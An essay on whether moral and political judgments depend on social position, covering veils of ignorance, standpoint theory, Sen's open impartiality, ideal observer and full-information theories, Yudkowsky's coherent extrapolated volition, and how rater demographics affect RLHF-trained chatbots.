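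Suppose that Maria, a cleaner, thinks a tax on high incomes is fair. Applied to her, the argument is:

1. If Maria had been rich, she would have thought the tax unfair.
2. Being poor did not give her better grounds for her view than rich people have for theirs.
3. Nobody has good reason to believe one thing over its rival unless she can justifiably think her grounds are better than her rivals'.
4. Maria therefore has no good reason to think the tax fair rather than unfair.

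This doesn't show that the tax is unfair, because a rich opponent who would support it if she were poor loses her reasons too. Both then need a way of judging the tax that doesn't depend on their incomes. A veil of ignorance or an impartial spectator is supposed to provide one.

The claim that a different position would have reversed someone's view is plausible for religion, but it is false for most people in most of the surveys. For example, European women and men differ only slightly in their support for redistribution. If sex alone caused that gap and pushed everyone in the same direction, changing a woman's sex would have only about a 6% chance of moving her across the midpoint between the two averages. The ventilator case is more troubling because, without the veil exercise, young people were twice as likely as older people to accept favouring the younger patient. If age alone caused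 that gap and pushed everyone in the same direction, half of the young people who accepted it would have rejected it at an older age. None of them can tell which half they are in, so each has some reason to be less confident.

### Every belief has a cause

Beliefs that come from upbringing can still be true. A person who learned at school that the earth is round might have believed it flat if she had grown up among flat-earthers, but this needn't worry her, because she has overwhelming evidence. Cohen makes this exception too. He is troubled only by cases in which people can find nothing except upbringing to explain why they disagree with their opponents.

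Cohen gives an example from philosophy. Most Oxford students in the 1960s accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. Most Harvard students rejected it, and Cohen could not believe that this was a coincidence. He had chosen Oxford because Europe sounded more exciting than Massachusetts. The blog post *Meta-Coherence vs. Humble Convictions* (2008) responds that whether he should keep his belief depends on how strong the reasons for rejecting the distinction are. If they are as strong as the reasons for accepting it, and each side is just more familiar with its own, he should lose confidence at once. If they are weaker, he was lucky to go to Oxford and can keep his belief.

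Boot, in a reply also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, objects that Cohen confuses what first caused a belief with what sustains it now. Someone may have got a belief from her upbringing, but if she has since examined the arguments, they are her reason for keeping it. People can also give up the beliefs they were raised with, as David Hume gave up Presbyterianism.

But position can also influence how people weigh the arguments, as it did in the lawsuit experiment. Participants there would sincerely have cited the arguments for their own side as their reasons. Boot accepts that upbringing affects reflection as well as belief. He concludes that people can rationally keep the views they grew up with, but only with some doubt.

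Some views that come from a particular place have nothing to do with self-interest. In the 1950s the philosopher Richard Brandt found that the Hopi in the American Southwest didn't object when children played with captured birds so roughly that the birds soon died. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain this, such as that birds feel no pain or receive a reward after death, and found none. He concluded that Hopi and white Americans simply had different attitudes.

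Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen sent employers across the United States letters from a fictitious job applicant with a criminal conviction. In one version, he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to fight. In the other, he had stolen a car. Among the 112 replies, southern employers were more sympathetic than northern ones to the killer, but not to the thief. Nisbett and Cohen trace the difference to the herders who settled the South, who had few police to protect them and relied on a reputation for violence to deter thieves.

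These employers were judging a stranger, and nothing suggests that they would have applied a different rule to themselves, so they would probably hold the same view if they didn't know their own identities. The view's history can still help us assess it. A southerner who defends the code because it prevents theft relies on a reason that mostly no longer applies, while one who values honour for its own sake does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) adds that either might change their mind after thinking more systematically about their moral beliefs, but we can't test this with the letters.

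### What people learn from their position

Maria could also reply that being poor did give her better grounds. Feminist standpoint theorists hold that people in subordinate positions often have better access to certain facts. Bowell (2011), in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, explains the theory's claim that marginalized people are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, so research on power should begin with their lives. A cleaner, for example, has to learn her employer's habits, while the employer can live comfortably without knowing the cleaner's rent. Wylie and Sismondo (2015), in *Standpoint Theory, in Science*, call this the "inversion" thesis, because people dismissed as ignorant may understand social relations better than those who dismiss them.

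People in subordinate positions can also fail to see their own disadvantage. Sen (1992), in *Objectivity and Position*, notes that rural Indian women rarely described their treatment as unequal, although they did worse than men on measures such as literacy, mortality and diseases linked to nutrition. A 1944 study in Bengal, after the famine, found that widows hardly ever reported poor health, while widowers complained of it constantly. Kerala had the longest life expectancy of any Indian state, over 70 years compared with 57 nationally, but also the most reported illness. People there were better educated and saw doctors more often, so they noticed more of their illnesses.

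Many defenders of the theory say that people achieve a standpoint by comparing experiences and thinking critically about them, and don't get one automatically by being poor or female. If they are right, the theory can accommodate these cases. Maria's position would make certain knowledge easier to get, but she would still have to show that she has it.

Sen calls an observation "positionally objective" if other people in the same position would make it too. For example, anyone on earth can confirm that the moon looks small from here. To find out how big it is, people have to combine observations from different positions and examine them critically, which Sen calls trans-positional objectivity. But a belief can be common in a society without being positionally objective. In a society that reserves skilled jobs for men, many people may think that women lack the skills. Sen denies that this belief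 is objective even from within that society, because someone living there could examine the evidence and conclude otherwise.

Rawls can reply that his choosers keep their general knowledge of society, so they can use whatever cleaners learn about low-paid work. This is a good reply if that knowledge has reached the textbooks, but often it hasn't. Wylie's *Why Standpoint Matters* describes authoritative knowledge as systematically partial, in particular towards men. American women popularized the term "sexual harassment" in the 1970s after comparing their experiences at work. Someone reasoning behind a veil of ignorance in 1960 could have read all the economics and sociology of the time and still overlooked sexual harassment. The remedy is to collect people's testimony before hiding their positions.

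### Particular people and imaginary ones

In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), Iris Marion Young argued that even someone with all the facts could not reason from outside every particular situation, body and set of feelings. She thought that people who try usually treat the outlook of the dominant group as neutral and everyone else's as special pleading.

Seyla Benhabib made a related argument in *The Generalized and the Concrete Other*. Behind Rawls's veil, the choosers have no histories, attachments or characters, so nothing distinguishes them and there is really only one chooser. Impartiality requires treating like cases alike, but she argued that we can't tell which cases are alike without knowing people's lives. Two employees who each ask for Friday off seem alike until we learn that one wants to go fishing and the other's father is dying.

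Susan Moller Okin probably gave the best defense of Rawls. A chooser who could turn out to be anyone must consider how an arrangement looks to each person, including people very unlike her. That takes more knowledge of particular lives, and more sympathy, than ordinary self-interest does. Frazer similarly argues that Rawls owes more than he admits to Hume and Smith, who gave emotion and imagination a part in moral judgment. Rawls also lifts his veil in stages, so a judge applying a law to a particular case knows all the facts about it. This deals with the employee whose father is dying, provided that whoever designed the rules left room for such cases. It does less to answer Young, because a person who imagines other lives badly can sincerely believe she has considered them all.

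Okin shared part of that worry. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she complained that Rawls had not listed sex among the facts his choosers don't know. She also objected that he had treated them as heads of families, which discouraged them from asking whether family life was just. She still thought the veil was a powerful tool for feminists. To explain its appeal, she described a cartoon in which three elderly male judges look down and see that they are heavily pregnant, and one suggests they reconsider a decision.

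Okin doubted that a man who grew up in a society divided by gender could imagine this well enough. If upbringing gives women and men different psychologies, they may reach different conclusions even when neither considers their own sex. When students chose tax rates before knowing their incomes, men were more confident of doing well, which shows how this could happen. Okin concluded that women must take part in working out principles of justice, and that women and men could fully share a standpoint only in a society without gender roles, where they raised children together.

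Rawls's distinction between his imaginary choosers and real people protects his theory from this objection but doesn't help anyone who wants to apply the theory. His later *Political Liberalism* (Rawls, 2005) partly addresses Okin's criticism by counting the family as part of the basic structure of society, so that principles of justice limit what can happen within it and guarantee women equal rights.

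### Asking outsiders

A whole society can be wrong in ways that hiding its members' identities won't correct. Suppose everyone in the society that reserves skilled jobs for men, including the women, believes women can't do the work. A chooser who didn't know her sex would still keep women out of those jobs, because she would think she was protecting everybody from bad workmanship.

Sen calls impartiality "closed" if it considers only the views of a group's own members and "open" if it also considers those of outsiders. According to openDemocracy's *Amartya Sen and idea of justice*, he accepts that Rawls's veil of ignorance removes vested interests but objects that it leaves the group's shared values unexamined. He prefers Adam Smith's impartial spectator, who can come from anywhere. Sen first set out the contrast in 2002 and developed it in *The Idea of Justice* in 2009 (Bréban and Gilardone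 2020).

Rawls's choosers are supposed to know true general facts, not local prejudices, so they would know that women can do electrical work. Elmore (2025), in *Sen on Open and Closed Impartiality*, argues that Rawls's theory has plenty of room for open impartiality. But real people don't know which of their beliefs are prejudices, and a visitor from a country with women electricians could point one out. Outsiders have local assumptions too. Norwegian and Chinese judges, for example, disagreed about a lottery winner's pay. Consulting several outsiders is therefore better than consulting one. Outsiders also can't consent on behalf of the people affected, and Sen acknowledges that an agreement among everyone affected has a moral force that an outsider's verdict lacks.

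### Why reasonable people disagree

By the 1990s, Rawls no longer expected careful reasoning to lead people to agree on most moral and religious questions. He listed six sources of disagreement, which he called the "burdens of judgment". Evidence is complex and conflicting. People who agree on what matters can weigh it differently. Moral concepts are vague in hard cases. A person's life experience affects how she assesses evidence and values. There are often serious considerations on both sides. And no society can make room for every value, so people have to choose among them.

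Of the burdens of judgment, total experience matters most here because it depends so much on social position. *The Burdens of Judgment and Fallibilism* explains that the list of burdens lets us see people who reject our deepest commitments as reasonable and conscientious. They need not be biased or badly informed. A nurse and a soldier may disagree about assisted dying because each has seen deaths that the other hasn't, and could not fully describe them to the other.

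This suggests a different response to Cohen's argument. Maria may keep her view even though she can't show that her grounds are better than her opponents', but there are limits to how she may act on it. In *The Burden of Total Experience and Epistemic Abstinence*, Althorpe (2019) argues that someone can be strongly convinced of a belief and still lack sufficient grounds to enforce it on people who reasonably disagree. In *Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls accepts that people who want politics to follow the whole truth as they see it will reject this.

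If reasonable people disagree about religion because their lives differ, they can presumably disagree about justice for the same reason. Rawls came to agree, at least in part, and described his own theory as one of several reasonable ones. The Polish and North American students who set very different minimum incomes behind a veil may have disagreed reasonably in this sense. But anyone can appeal to the burdens of judgment, including an employer who simply doesn't want to pay more.

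### Partial parents

Some differences between people in different positions only look like moral disagreements. In *Values, Reasons and Perspectives*, Thomas (1997) asks whether two people who face the same situation and agree about the values in it could still reach different conclusions about what they ought to do. Sen thinks they can. Macbeth, who murdered Duncan, has reason to regard the death differently from someone who only failed to prevent it, and everyone can agree that he does. In a *Journal of Philosophy* article, Sen distinguishes this from judgments that depend on who is making them. A mother's special duty to her child doesn't depend on who is judging, since childless people can recognize it too.

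Impartial choosers could have good reason to want partial parents. Suppose a town has 1,000 parents and 1,000 children, and each parent has an hour a day for childcare. If each parent looks after one child, every child gets an hour with someone who knows them. If each parent divides the hour equally among all the children, every child still gets an hour in total, but only 3.6 seconds from each parent. A chooser who might turn out to be any of these children would want parents to favour their own.

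She might also turn out to be an orphan or have parents who neglect her, so she would want schooling and medical care that don't depend on parents. She would also limit what parents may do. For example, a mother may help her son study for an exam, but not raise his mark if she is the examiner. Similarly, Rawls holds that principles of justice constrain the family from outside, but that parents don't have to apply them when deciding which child gets the bigger bedroom.

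The philosopher Bernard Williams objected that a man who saves his drowning wife because an impartial rule permits it has "one thought too many", and that he should save her because she is his wife. But a rule can have an impartial justification even if nobody acts because of it, and the town works better if parents rarely think about its rules.

This defence doesn't cover everything people believe while in a role. Impartial choosers may want lawyers to argue for their clients, since courts then hear both sides, but they have no reason to want lawyers to overestimate what the judge will award. Likewise, a country may need diplomats who press its interests. But the American and Chinese students had to say which division of climate costs was fair, and loyalty to their country is no reason to think a division is fair.

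### Separating bias, information and values

People who disagree can find out a good deal about why by removing one possible cause at a time.

| Step | What the disagreement was about if it ends here |
|---|---|
| State each view as a rule for anyone in the same role | Role duties that both sides accept |
| Share and check what each side has seen | Information |
| Judge the same problem for strangers, or with equal odds of being on either side | Bias |
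| Explain the other side's reasons to its satisfaction, and ask outsiders | Values that someone had not examined |

If people still disagree after all four steps, they probably have a reasonable difference in values, though new evidence or a new argument could change that. Information should come before impartiality, because someone who doesn't know which side she is on still has the same beliefs about the facts. It also helps if each side first lists the weaknesses in its own case, since people read evidence selectively.

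A restaurant owner and a waiter may disagree about a higher minimum wage. They can probably agree that it's acceptable for any owner to try to keep costs down and for any waiter to ask for higher pay, so that isn't the dispute. The closed restaurants and unpaid rents they remember are real, but neither knows how common such cases are. They could learn more from records of towns that have already raised their minimum wage.

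Suppose they now agree on the likely effects. They can each consider a similar raise for shop assistants in a distant city. If the owner supports it there but opposes it at home, she is probably biased, unless she can point to a relevant difference. Perhaps restaurants have thinner profit margins than shops. That is a factual claim, so they should check it before accusing her of bias. The waiter has to pass the same test. He might consider a raise for shop assistants that would make his groceries more expensive.

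After impartial reflection, a restaurant owner may still think adults should be free to agree on any wage, while a waiter thinks nobody who works full time should be poor. If each can state the other's view fairly, and people with no stake in the wage are also divided, the owner and the waiter have no good reason to call each other biased or ignorant. They can still bargain over the wage or put it to a vote.

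## Working out what people would value on reflection

The restaurant owner and the waiter have limited time to think about the minimum wage, so they will never find out what they would think with unlimited time and evidence. Several philosophers hold that what is right or good is whatever people would approve of or want after such ideal reflection.

Each of these theories relies on an idealization procedure, a rule that replaces people's present values with those they would hold under better conditions. Whether the procedure gives a single answer depends on whether views tied to social position converge. If the owner and the waiter would still disagree after reflection, there are at least two answers to what people would want, and someone must decide whose reflection counts or how to combine the results.

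### A perfect judge

Roderick Firth's 1952 theory removes the human limits from Adam Smith's impartial spectator. For Firth, calling an act wrong means that any "ideal observer" would react to it in a certain way, roughly with disapproval. The theory doesn't draw on any actual person's views. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how each outcome would feel to everyone, has no personal interests or attachments, and is consistent, but is otherwise a normal human being. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of such an observer will be "a partial description of God".

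The procedure eliminates personal stakes and ignorance, but normal people still have different values. Suppose one ideal observer had Norwegian values and another had Chinese ones, and they disagreed about whether a lottery winner should share. Ideal observers would then not all disapprove of keeping the money, nor would they all approve. According to Ben-Moshe, Thomas Carson concluded in 1984 that if ideal observers agree on only some questions, only those have objectively correct answers.

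Critics also object that nobody can know what an all-knowing being would think. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, replies that we can predict how a bat will react even though we can't navigate by echo. We can likewise be confident that an ideal observer would condemn torture. This reply works well for torture but less well for the minimum wage, because the owner and the waiter would each sincerely expect the observer to take their side.

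Ben-Moshe prefers a less godlike observer, whose outlook people can build up from actual encounters. His example is John Newton, an English slave-ship captain who became an abolitionist. In a 1788 essay, Newton answered claims that Africans were savages by recalling that he had often slept safely in their towns with only a mat for a door. His conversion to Christianity may explain part of the change, but his arguments rely on what he had seen and on imagining the captives' fear. Experience alone was not enough, since most slave traders had seen the same things.

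### Fully informed people

Richard Brandt and Peter Railton started with actual people and their desires. In 1979 Brandt proposed testing desires by "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person is confronted with the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. A student who wants to be a surgeon only because her parents admire surgeons might stop wanting it once she pictured the work clearly. In his view, the desires that survive are rational and determine what is good for her. Brandt then asked which moral code fully rational people would support for a society they expected to live in. But a fully informed restaurant owner still knows that she owns the restaurant, so she and her waiter might support different codes.

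In Railton's 1986 account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her, making no mistakes in reasoning, would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk. He is dehydrated and milk would make him worse, so a fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. For moral questions, Railton counts the informed interests of everyone affected equally. A waiter's informed interests still depend on being a waiter, and impartiality enters only when everyone's interests are added up.

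### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an AI powerful enough to shape humanity's future should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had spent longer developing together. The proposal is usually called CEV.

The AI starts with the minds of everyone now alive and extrapolates, meaning it predicts how each person's wishes would change under those conditions. In the simplest case, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated wish is for box B. In a harder case, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, though he says he is protecting others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody, so the extrapolated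 Fred rejects the murder.

Much as with Fred's hatred, CEV would remove self-serving bias from people who wish they were fair, probably including most who hadn't noticed their bias. But it would leave partiality in someone who, on reflection, is content to favour her own class or country.

Extrapolating what a person would value may not give a clear answer. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for unpredictability in the result, as when a person could become either a libertarian or a socialist. He uses "muddle" for self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are today.

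The result is whatever coheres, meaning that many extrapolated people strongly agree on it and few strongly object. Unlike in a majority vote, a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. Where the outcome depends on choices humanity hasn't made yet, the AI should leave the options open, and if people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop instead of guessing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a later version, in which the AI acts only to the extent that most extrapolated people would want the same things.

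Yudkowsky doubted his rules for conflict within two days of writing them. A rule that demands compromise is hard to abolish if abolishing it also takes compromise, so he decided that such rules might belong in the society people eventually choose rather than in the AI's initial design. The original proposal therefore leaves open how to settle conflicts at the start.

Yudkowsky did offer a test for the people who build such a system. They may recommend any policy, but he deletes their names from the advice before reading it, so nobody can recommend being put in charge. This is a veil of ignorance for choosing the procedure, but it doesn't hide people's values, so a believer could still recommend following her scripture. Yudkowsky responds by asking what she would advise a cautious programmer of another faith, who would ignore that recommendation.

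### A gap of 30 points

An example with invented figures shows how much disagreement such procedures might leave unsettled. High and low earners say what tax rate on high incomes would be fair, and for simplicity everyone within a group agrees. The groups start 30 percentage points apart. Their personal stakes in the tax rate account for 15 of those points, different beliefs about the effects of taxes for 9, and different values for 6.

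| Invented example | High earners | Low earners | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present views | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Without stake | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Without stake and fully informed | 44% | 50% | 6 |

Impartiality removes half of the gap, and adding information raises the total removed to 80%. The remaining 6 points come from differences in values, so neither impartiality nor information will necessarily remove those points.

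Reflection would still have narrowed the disagreement a lot. Both groups now think that 30% is too low and 60% too high, so an AI following CEV could rule out both rates and leave people to choose a rate between 44% and 50%. Firth could say that 30% is unfair if all ideal observers fall within the same range, but his theory would give no correct answer to whether 44% is fairer than 50%.

If someone must pick a single rate, the choice depends on how many people hold each social position. Before reflection, the average of everyone's views is 57% if nine people in ten are low earners and 33% if only one in ten is. After reflection, the averages are 49.4% and 44.6%. The make-up of the population can therefore change the average by 24 points before reflection and by about 5 afterwards, so who counts as a member still matters.

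In real disagreements, the effects of stake and factual beliefs are harder to separate, because people's stake can influence what they believe. Plaintiffs and defendants in the lawsuit experiment, for example, interpreted the evidence in ways that suited them. If high earners believe that taxes are harmful partly because that belief suits them, some of the 9 points come from their stake. Removing their stake before they study the evidence would then work better than removing it afterwards.

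### Reflecting first or becoming impartial first

There are two ways to combine reflection with impartiality. One is to idealize each person separately, letting her keep her own interests, and then combine the results. The other is to make everyone impartial first. The two methods can give opposite answers even with the same people and facts.

Suppose that 100 villagers vote on a bypass. Everyone knows that 60 of them would each gain €100 from it and the other 40 would each lose €300. If the villagers vote in their own interests, the bypass wins 60 to 40. Suppose instead that each villager votes as if she had an equal chance of being any of the 100. She then faces a 60% chance of gaining €100 and a 40% chance of losing €300, which is an average loss of €60. Unless some of them enjoy risk, they all vote against the bypass.

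The order stops mattering here if the village adds up gains and losses instead of counting votes. Gains of €6,000 and losses of €12,000 make a net loss of €60 per person, the same figure the impartial villager calculated. This is why Railton, who counts everyone's interests equally at the end, could reach the same verdict as a theory that starts with impartiality. CEV also gives weight to strong wishes, so the 40 losers might block the bypass. But a person can feel strongly about a small loss. For example, a rich taxpayer might oppose a tax more strongly than a poor one supports it.

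In the tax example, if people were given information but kept their stake in the outcome, high earners would favor a 34% rate and low earners a 55% rate. If low earners are the majority, a vote would set the rate at 55%, compared with 50% if everyone had become impartial first. The 5-point difference comes from the majority's self-interest, which remains even when nobody believes anything false.

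Making everyone impartial first avoids this, but it isn't neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) points out that moral impartiality is a substantive idea that philosophers disagree about. Anyone who imposes it must already have decided whether foreigners count as much as fellow citizens, and how far parents may favour their children. People might reject those decisions on reflection, but the procedure would already have changed the values they need to judge them.

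### Whether one person can grasp every life

David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) raised a problem for theories that rely on fully informed people. To advise someone on how to live, a fully informed version of her would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside. Sobel argued that no one could. Part of living with an unquestioned faith, for example, is never having seriously considered the alternatives, and someone who remembers life as an atheist can't have that experience. Living each life in turn and forgetting the others wouldn't solve the problem, because to compare the lives she would have to remember them all at once, and the memories would then affect one another.

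Rosati added that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A shy person may have to become outgoing before she can see what is good about a very sociable life. By then her character has changed, and it is unclear why her new opinion should determine what is good for the shy person she was. Harsanyi's observer, who has to take on everyone's tastes in turn, faces the same difficulty.

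One reply is that an adviser needs reliable knowledge of how lives go, and can have it without experiencing them all. Kawall's point about the bat applies here too. The problem is also smaller for many disputes between social positions, because they involve only a few kinds of life. Some restaurant owners, for example, used to be waiters and know both lives from experience.

People who have lived in two social positions don't necessarily give both equal weight. In the Danish survey, people's views of fairness mostly followed their current income rank, not their past one. A former waiter who now owns a business may remember being unable to pay her rent and still judge the minimum wage from an owner's point of view.

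### Different starting points and different routes

Michael Smith made the best-known case for convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He held that people have a reason to do something if their fully rational selves would want them to do it. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, no false ones, and a coherent set of desires. Smith argued that all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances. In support, he pointed out that people argue about morality as if the arguments could lead them to one answer, and that some old disputes, such as the one over slavery, have largely ended. He accepted that if fully rational people would not converge, there would be no moral reasons of the kind we suppose.

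But people can come to agree for reasons other than reflection. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives the example of polygamy among Mormons. Their church had endorsed it, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. A historian looking only at their beliefs might conclude that they had reasoned their way to the majority's view.

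Sharon Street rejects Smith's conclusion. She argues that people can assess their values only against other values they hold. Two people with different starting values could therefore become fully informed and consistent and still disagree, without either having made a mistake. Her examples include an imaginary Caligula who wants above all to torture others and whose values contain no contradiction. Smith can reply that this Caligula is irrational, but it is hard to say what rule of reasoning Caligula has broken.

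Street's argument shows that disagreement is possible, but not how common it would be. The owner and the waiter have far more in common with each other than with Caligula. We can't settle by philosophy alone whether they start close enough together to converge, because that depends on what people are like.

Even one person may arrive at different values depending on how she reflects. Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that there are many ways to idealize someone and that often nothing makes one of them correct. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it. If the answer depends on her present attitudes, she can't discover that they were mistaken about how to reflect. If it depends on her idealized attitudes, the reasoning is circular, since a person who read the novel and became an egoist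 would probably be glad she had read it.

Social position can also influence the choice of how to reflect. A rich person and a poor person might both sincerely recommend full information but disagree about whether to begin with an economics textbook or a year living on a low wage. If the order affects what they end up valuing, each has a stake in which comes first.

Carlsmith thinks reflection can still help. Nearly all the people someone could become might still reject certain things, such as torturing cats. He suggests treating these possible selves as advisers and accepting that the actual person has to choose in the end. That may work for an individual, but a society would still have to decide whose advisers to follow.

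### Compromise after reflection

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right values, even with help from superintelligent AI. They think people now agree about goods such as health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology has made them plentiful, people will have to decide what they want them for. Even two committed utilitarians would need to agree on which experiences are best, and on what kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Objective moral truths, if they exist, may seem so strange that people won't act on them. If there are none, people with different starting points have little reason to reach exactly the same view.

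This pessimism depends on a demanding standard. The essay is about whether humanity will achieve most of the value the future could contain, and it assumes that a small moral error could lose most of that value. Small differences matter less in disputes about taxes or ventilators, because people who agree to within 6 points have little left to argue about.

People may still have a large personal stake in moral questions as everyone gets richer, even though an extra thousand dollars matters less to a millionaire. Forethought offers some evidence for this. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. They may give more later in life, but great wealth has evidently not made most of them indifferent to having more.

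Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise. Suppose Annie cares about recycling and Bob cares about litter. If he starts recycling in return for her no longer littering, both will think the world has improved. On a larger scale, people with conventional values could have the Milky Way while utilitarians take the other galaxies. Such trades work best when people care about different things. Two people who want to devote the same resources to rival gods can offer each other less than either can offer an environmentalist. Arguments like these led MacAskill to raise his estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

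Bargaining also reintroduces the influence of social position, because the result depends on each side's power and on what happens if they fail to agree. An owner with savings can hold out longer than a waiter who has to pay rent on Friday, even if both have reflected impartially. Moorhouse and MacAskill also worry about threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to extract concessions from someone who does. Under majority rule, a majority could ban something it mildly dislikes but a minority values highly.

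In April 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum devoted a week to the series containing the essay (Tremlett 2026, *Better Futures Highlight Week*). A contribution to the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to remain recognizably human with people who hope for successors whose values are very different from ours. Both groups want to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, but they may disagree deeply about what should come next. They may be able to compromise, but this pattern fits Yudkowsky's expectation that people will agree more readily on what to prevent than on what to create.

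### Ten minutes and ten years

The veil experiments were very short, so they may not show where longer reflection leads. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same spot will still be close after 10 metres, whichever directions they take, but may be far apart after 100 miles.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why a short exercise can't establish whether long reflection would bring people's views together. Suppose that each ten-minute session of reflection moves a person's preferred tax rate up or down at random by a tenth of a point. After one session, two people who started in agreement will typically be about 0.14 points apart, which no experiment of ordinary size could detect. After an hour a day for ten years, or 21,900 sessions, they will typically be about 21 points apart. If each session also moves both of them one thousandth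 of the way towards a shared view, the gap after one session will be almost the same, but over the ten years they will typically stay within about 3 points of each other.

We can therefore learn little about long reflection from the ventilator exercise, even if its result for older people holds up. It shows that people's judgments can move closer together, at least briefly, after they imagine having an equal chance of being either patient. In the invented tax example, that corresponds to removing some of the 15 points due to stake. Participants had no chance to check each other's facts or examine their values, and long reflection would have to deal with both of those parts of a disagreement.

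Researchers could learn more by bringing the same people back every month for a year. Owners and workers could study the same evidence, argue with each other, and judge the same cases each time. If the gap between their judgments kept shrinking, that would be some evidence that they tend towards a shared view. If it shrank at first and then levelled off or grew, the early agreement would be a poor guide to where people end up.

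So far, philosophers and economists have reflected the longest on impartial choice. Harsanyi and Rawls both worked on the subject for decades and knew each other's arguments well, but they never agreed on what a person behind a veil of ignorance should choose.

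## What this means for AI systems meant to serve people who disagree

AI companies can't wait decades for people to finish reflecting. They collect quick judgments from a limited number of people, and those judgments influence how a chatbot answers everyone else. If moral views vary with social position, the chatbot's answers may depend on whom the company asked.

### From ratings to answers

A language model first learns to continue text from a huge collection of documents. Most companies then turn it into an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. From these choices the company trains a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. In the standard formula, the scores predict the raters' choices like this:

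P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The company then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores.

If 59% of raters prefer A, its score comes out 0.36 higher than B's. The difference is the same whether the other 41% come from every part of the population or are nearly all over 60. Training can also magnify a majority. A setting usually written β controls how closely the assistant must stick to its earlier behaviour. An assistant that used to give A and B equally often will now give them in the ratio e^((r_A − r_B)/β) to 1, where r_A and r_B are the two scores. It will give A 59% of the time if β is 1, which matches the share of raters who prefer A, but 97% of the time if β is 0.1.

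Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that such comparisons don't record why a rater chose an answer, how much she cared, or whether she was thinking of herself or of the public good. The last distinction mattered in the ventilator study, where many young people didn't approve of the choice they wanted for themselves.

### How far groups differ over AI answers

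Much of this research began with two datasets, DICES (2023) and PRISM (2024). For DICES, 123 people rated the safety of each conversation with a chatbot. They agreed little, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that their demographics did little to explain why. PRISM asked 1,500 people in 75 countries what they wanted from AI. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed the replies and found that 49% asked for truthfulness, while fewer than 25% asked for any other single value. People also meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted facts that others would find offensive.

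Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured gaps between groups more directly. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts. The reported percentages come from an ordinal regression, so they probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating. The last column of the table converts them on that assumption, using a point on the scale that half of the comparison group would exceed.

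| Group and comparison | Rating | Reported difference | Share exceeding that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypically biased | −20.9% | 44% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpful | −40.6% | 37% |

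The gap between women and men is about 5 points at the middle of the scale, which is modest and in line with the surveys of moral values. The gap may be smaller for everyday answers, since these prompts were about gender and the answers came from a small model without safety filtering. In *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses* (2025), people compared original answers with safer versions and preferred the safer version 66.8% of the time, with no significant differences by location, language or experience.

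Age made the most difference to how people ranked AI models in the largest study. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain talk to two of 28 models at once and choose the one they preferred. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model by the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain it came second and tenth in the same age groups.

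These shifts look bigger than they are, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so small differences in preference can move a model several places. The shifts also have little to do with morality, since participants called it a tie 65% of the time when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. All three researchers work for Prolific, which recruits participants for studies like this one and so benefits if companies want more varied raters. The researchers didn't examine gender or education.

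In *CompanionSim* (2026), people's ratings of how AI companions behave also differed across four countries. They were highest in Nigeria, and higher in India than in Britain or the United States, though some of this variation may come from how people use rating scales.

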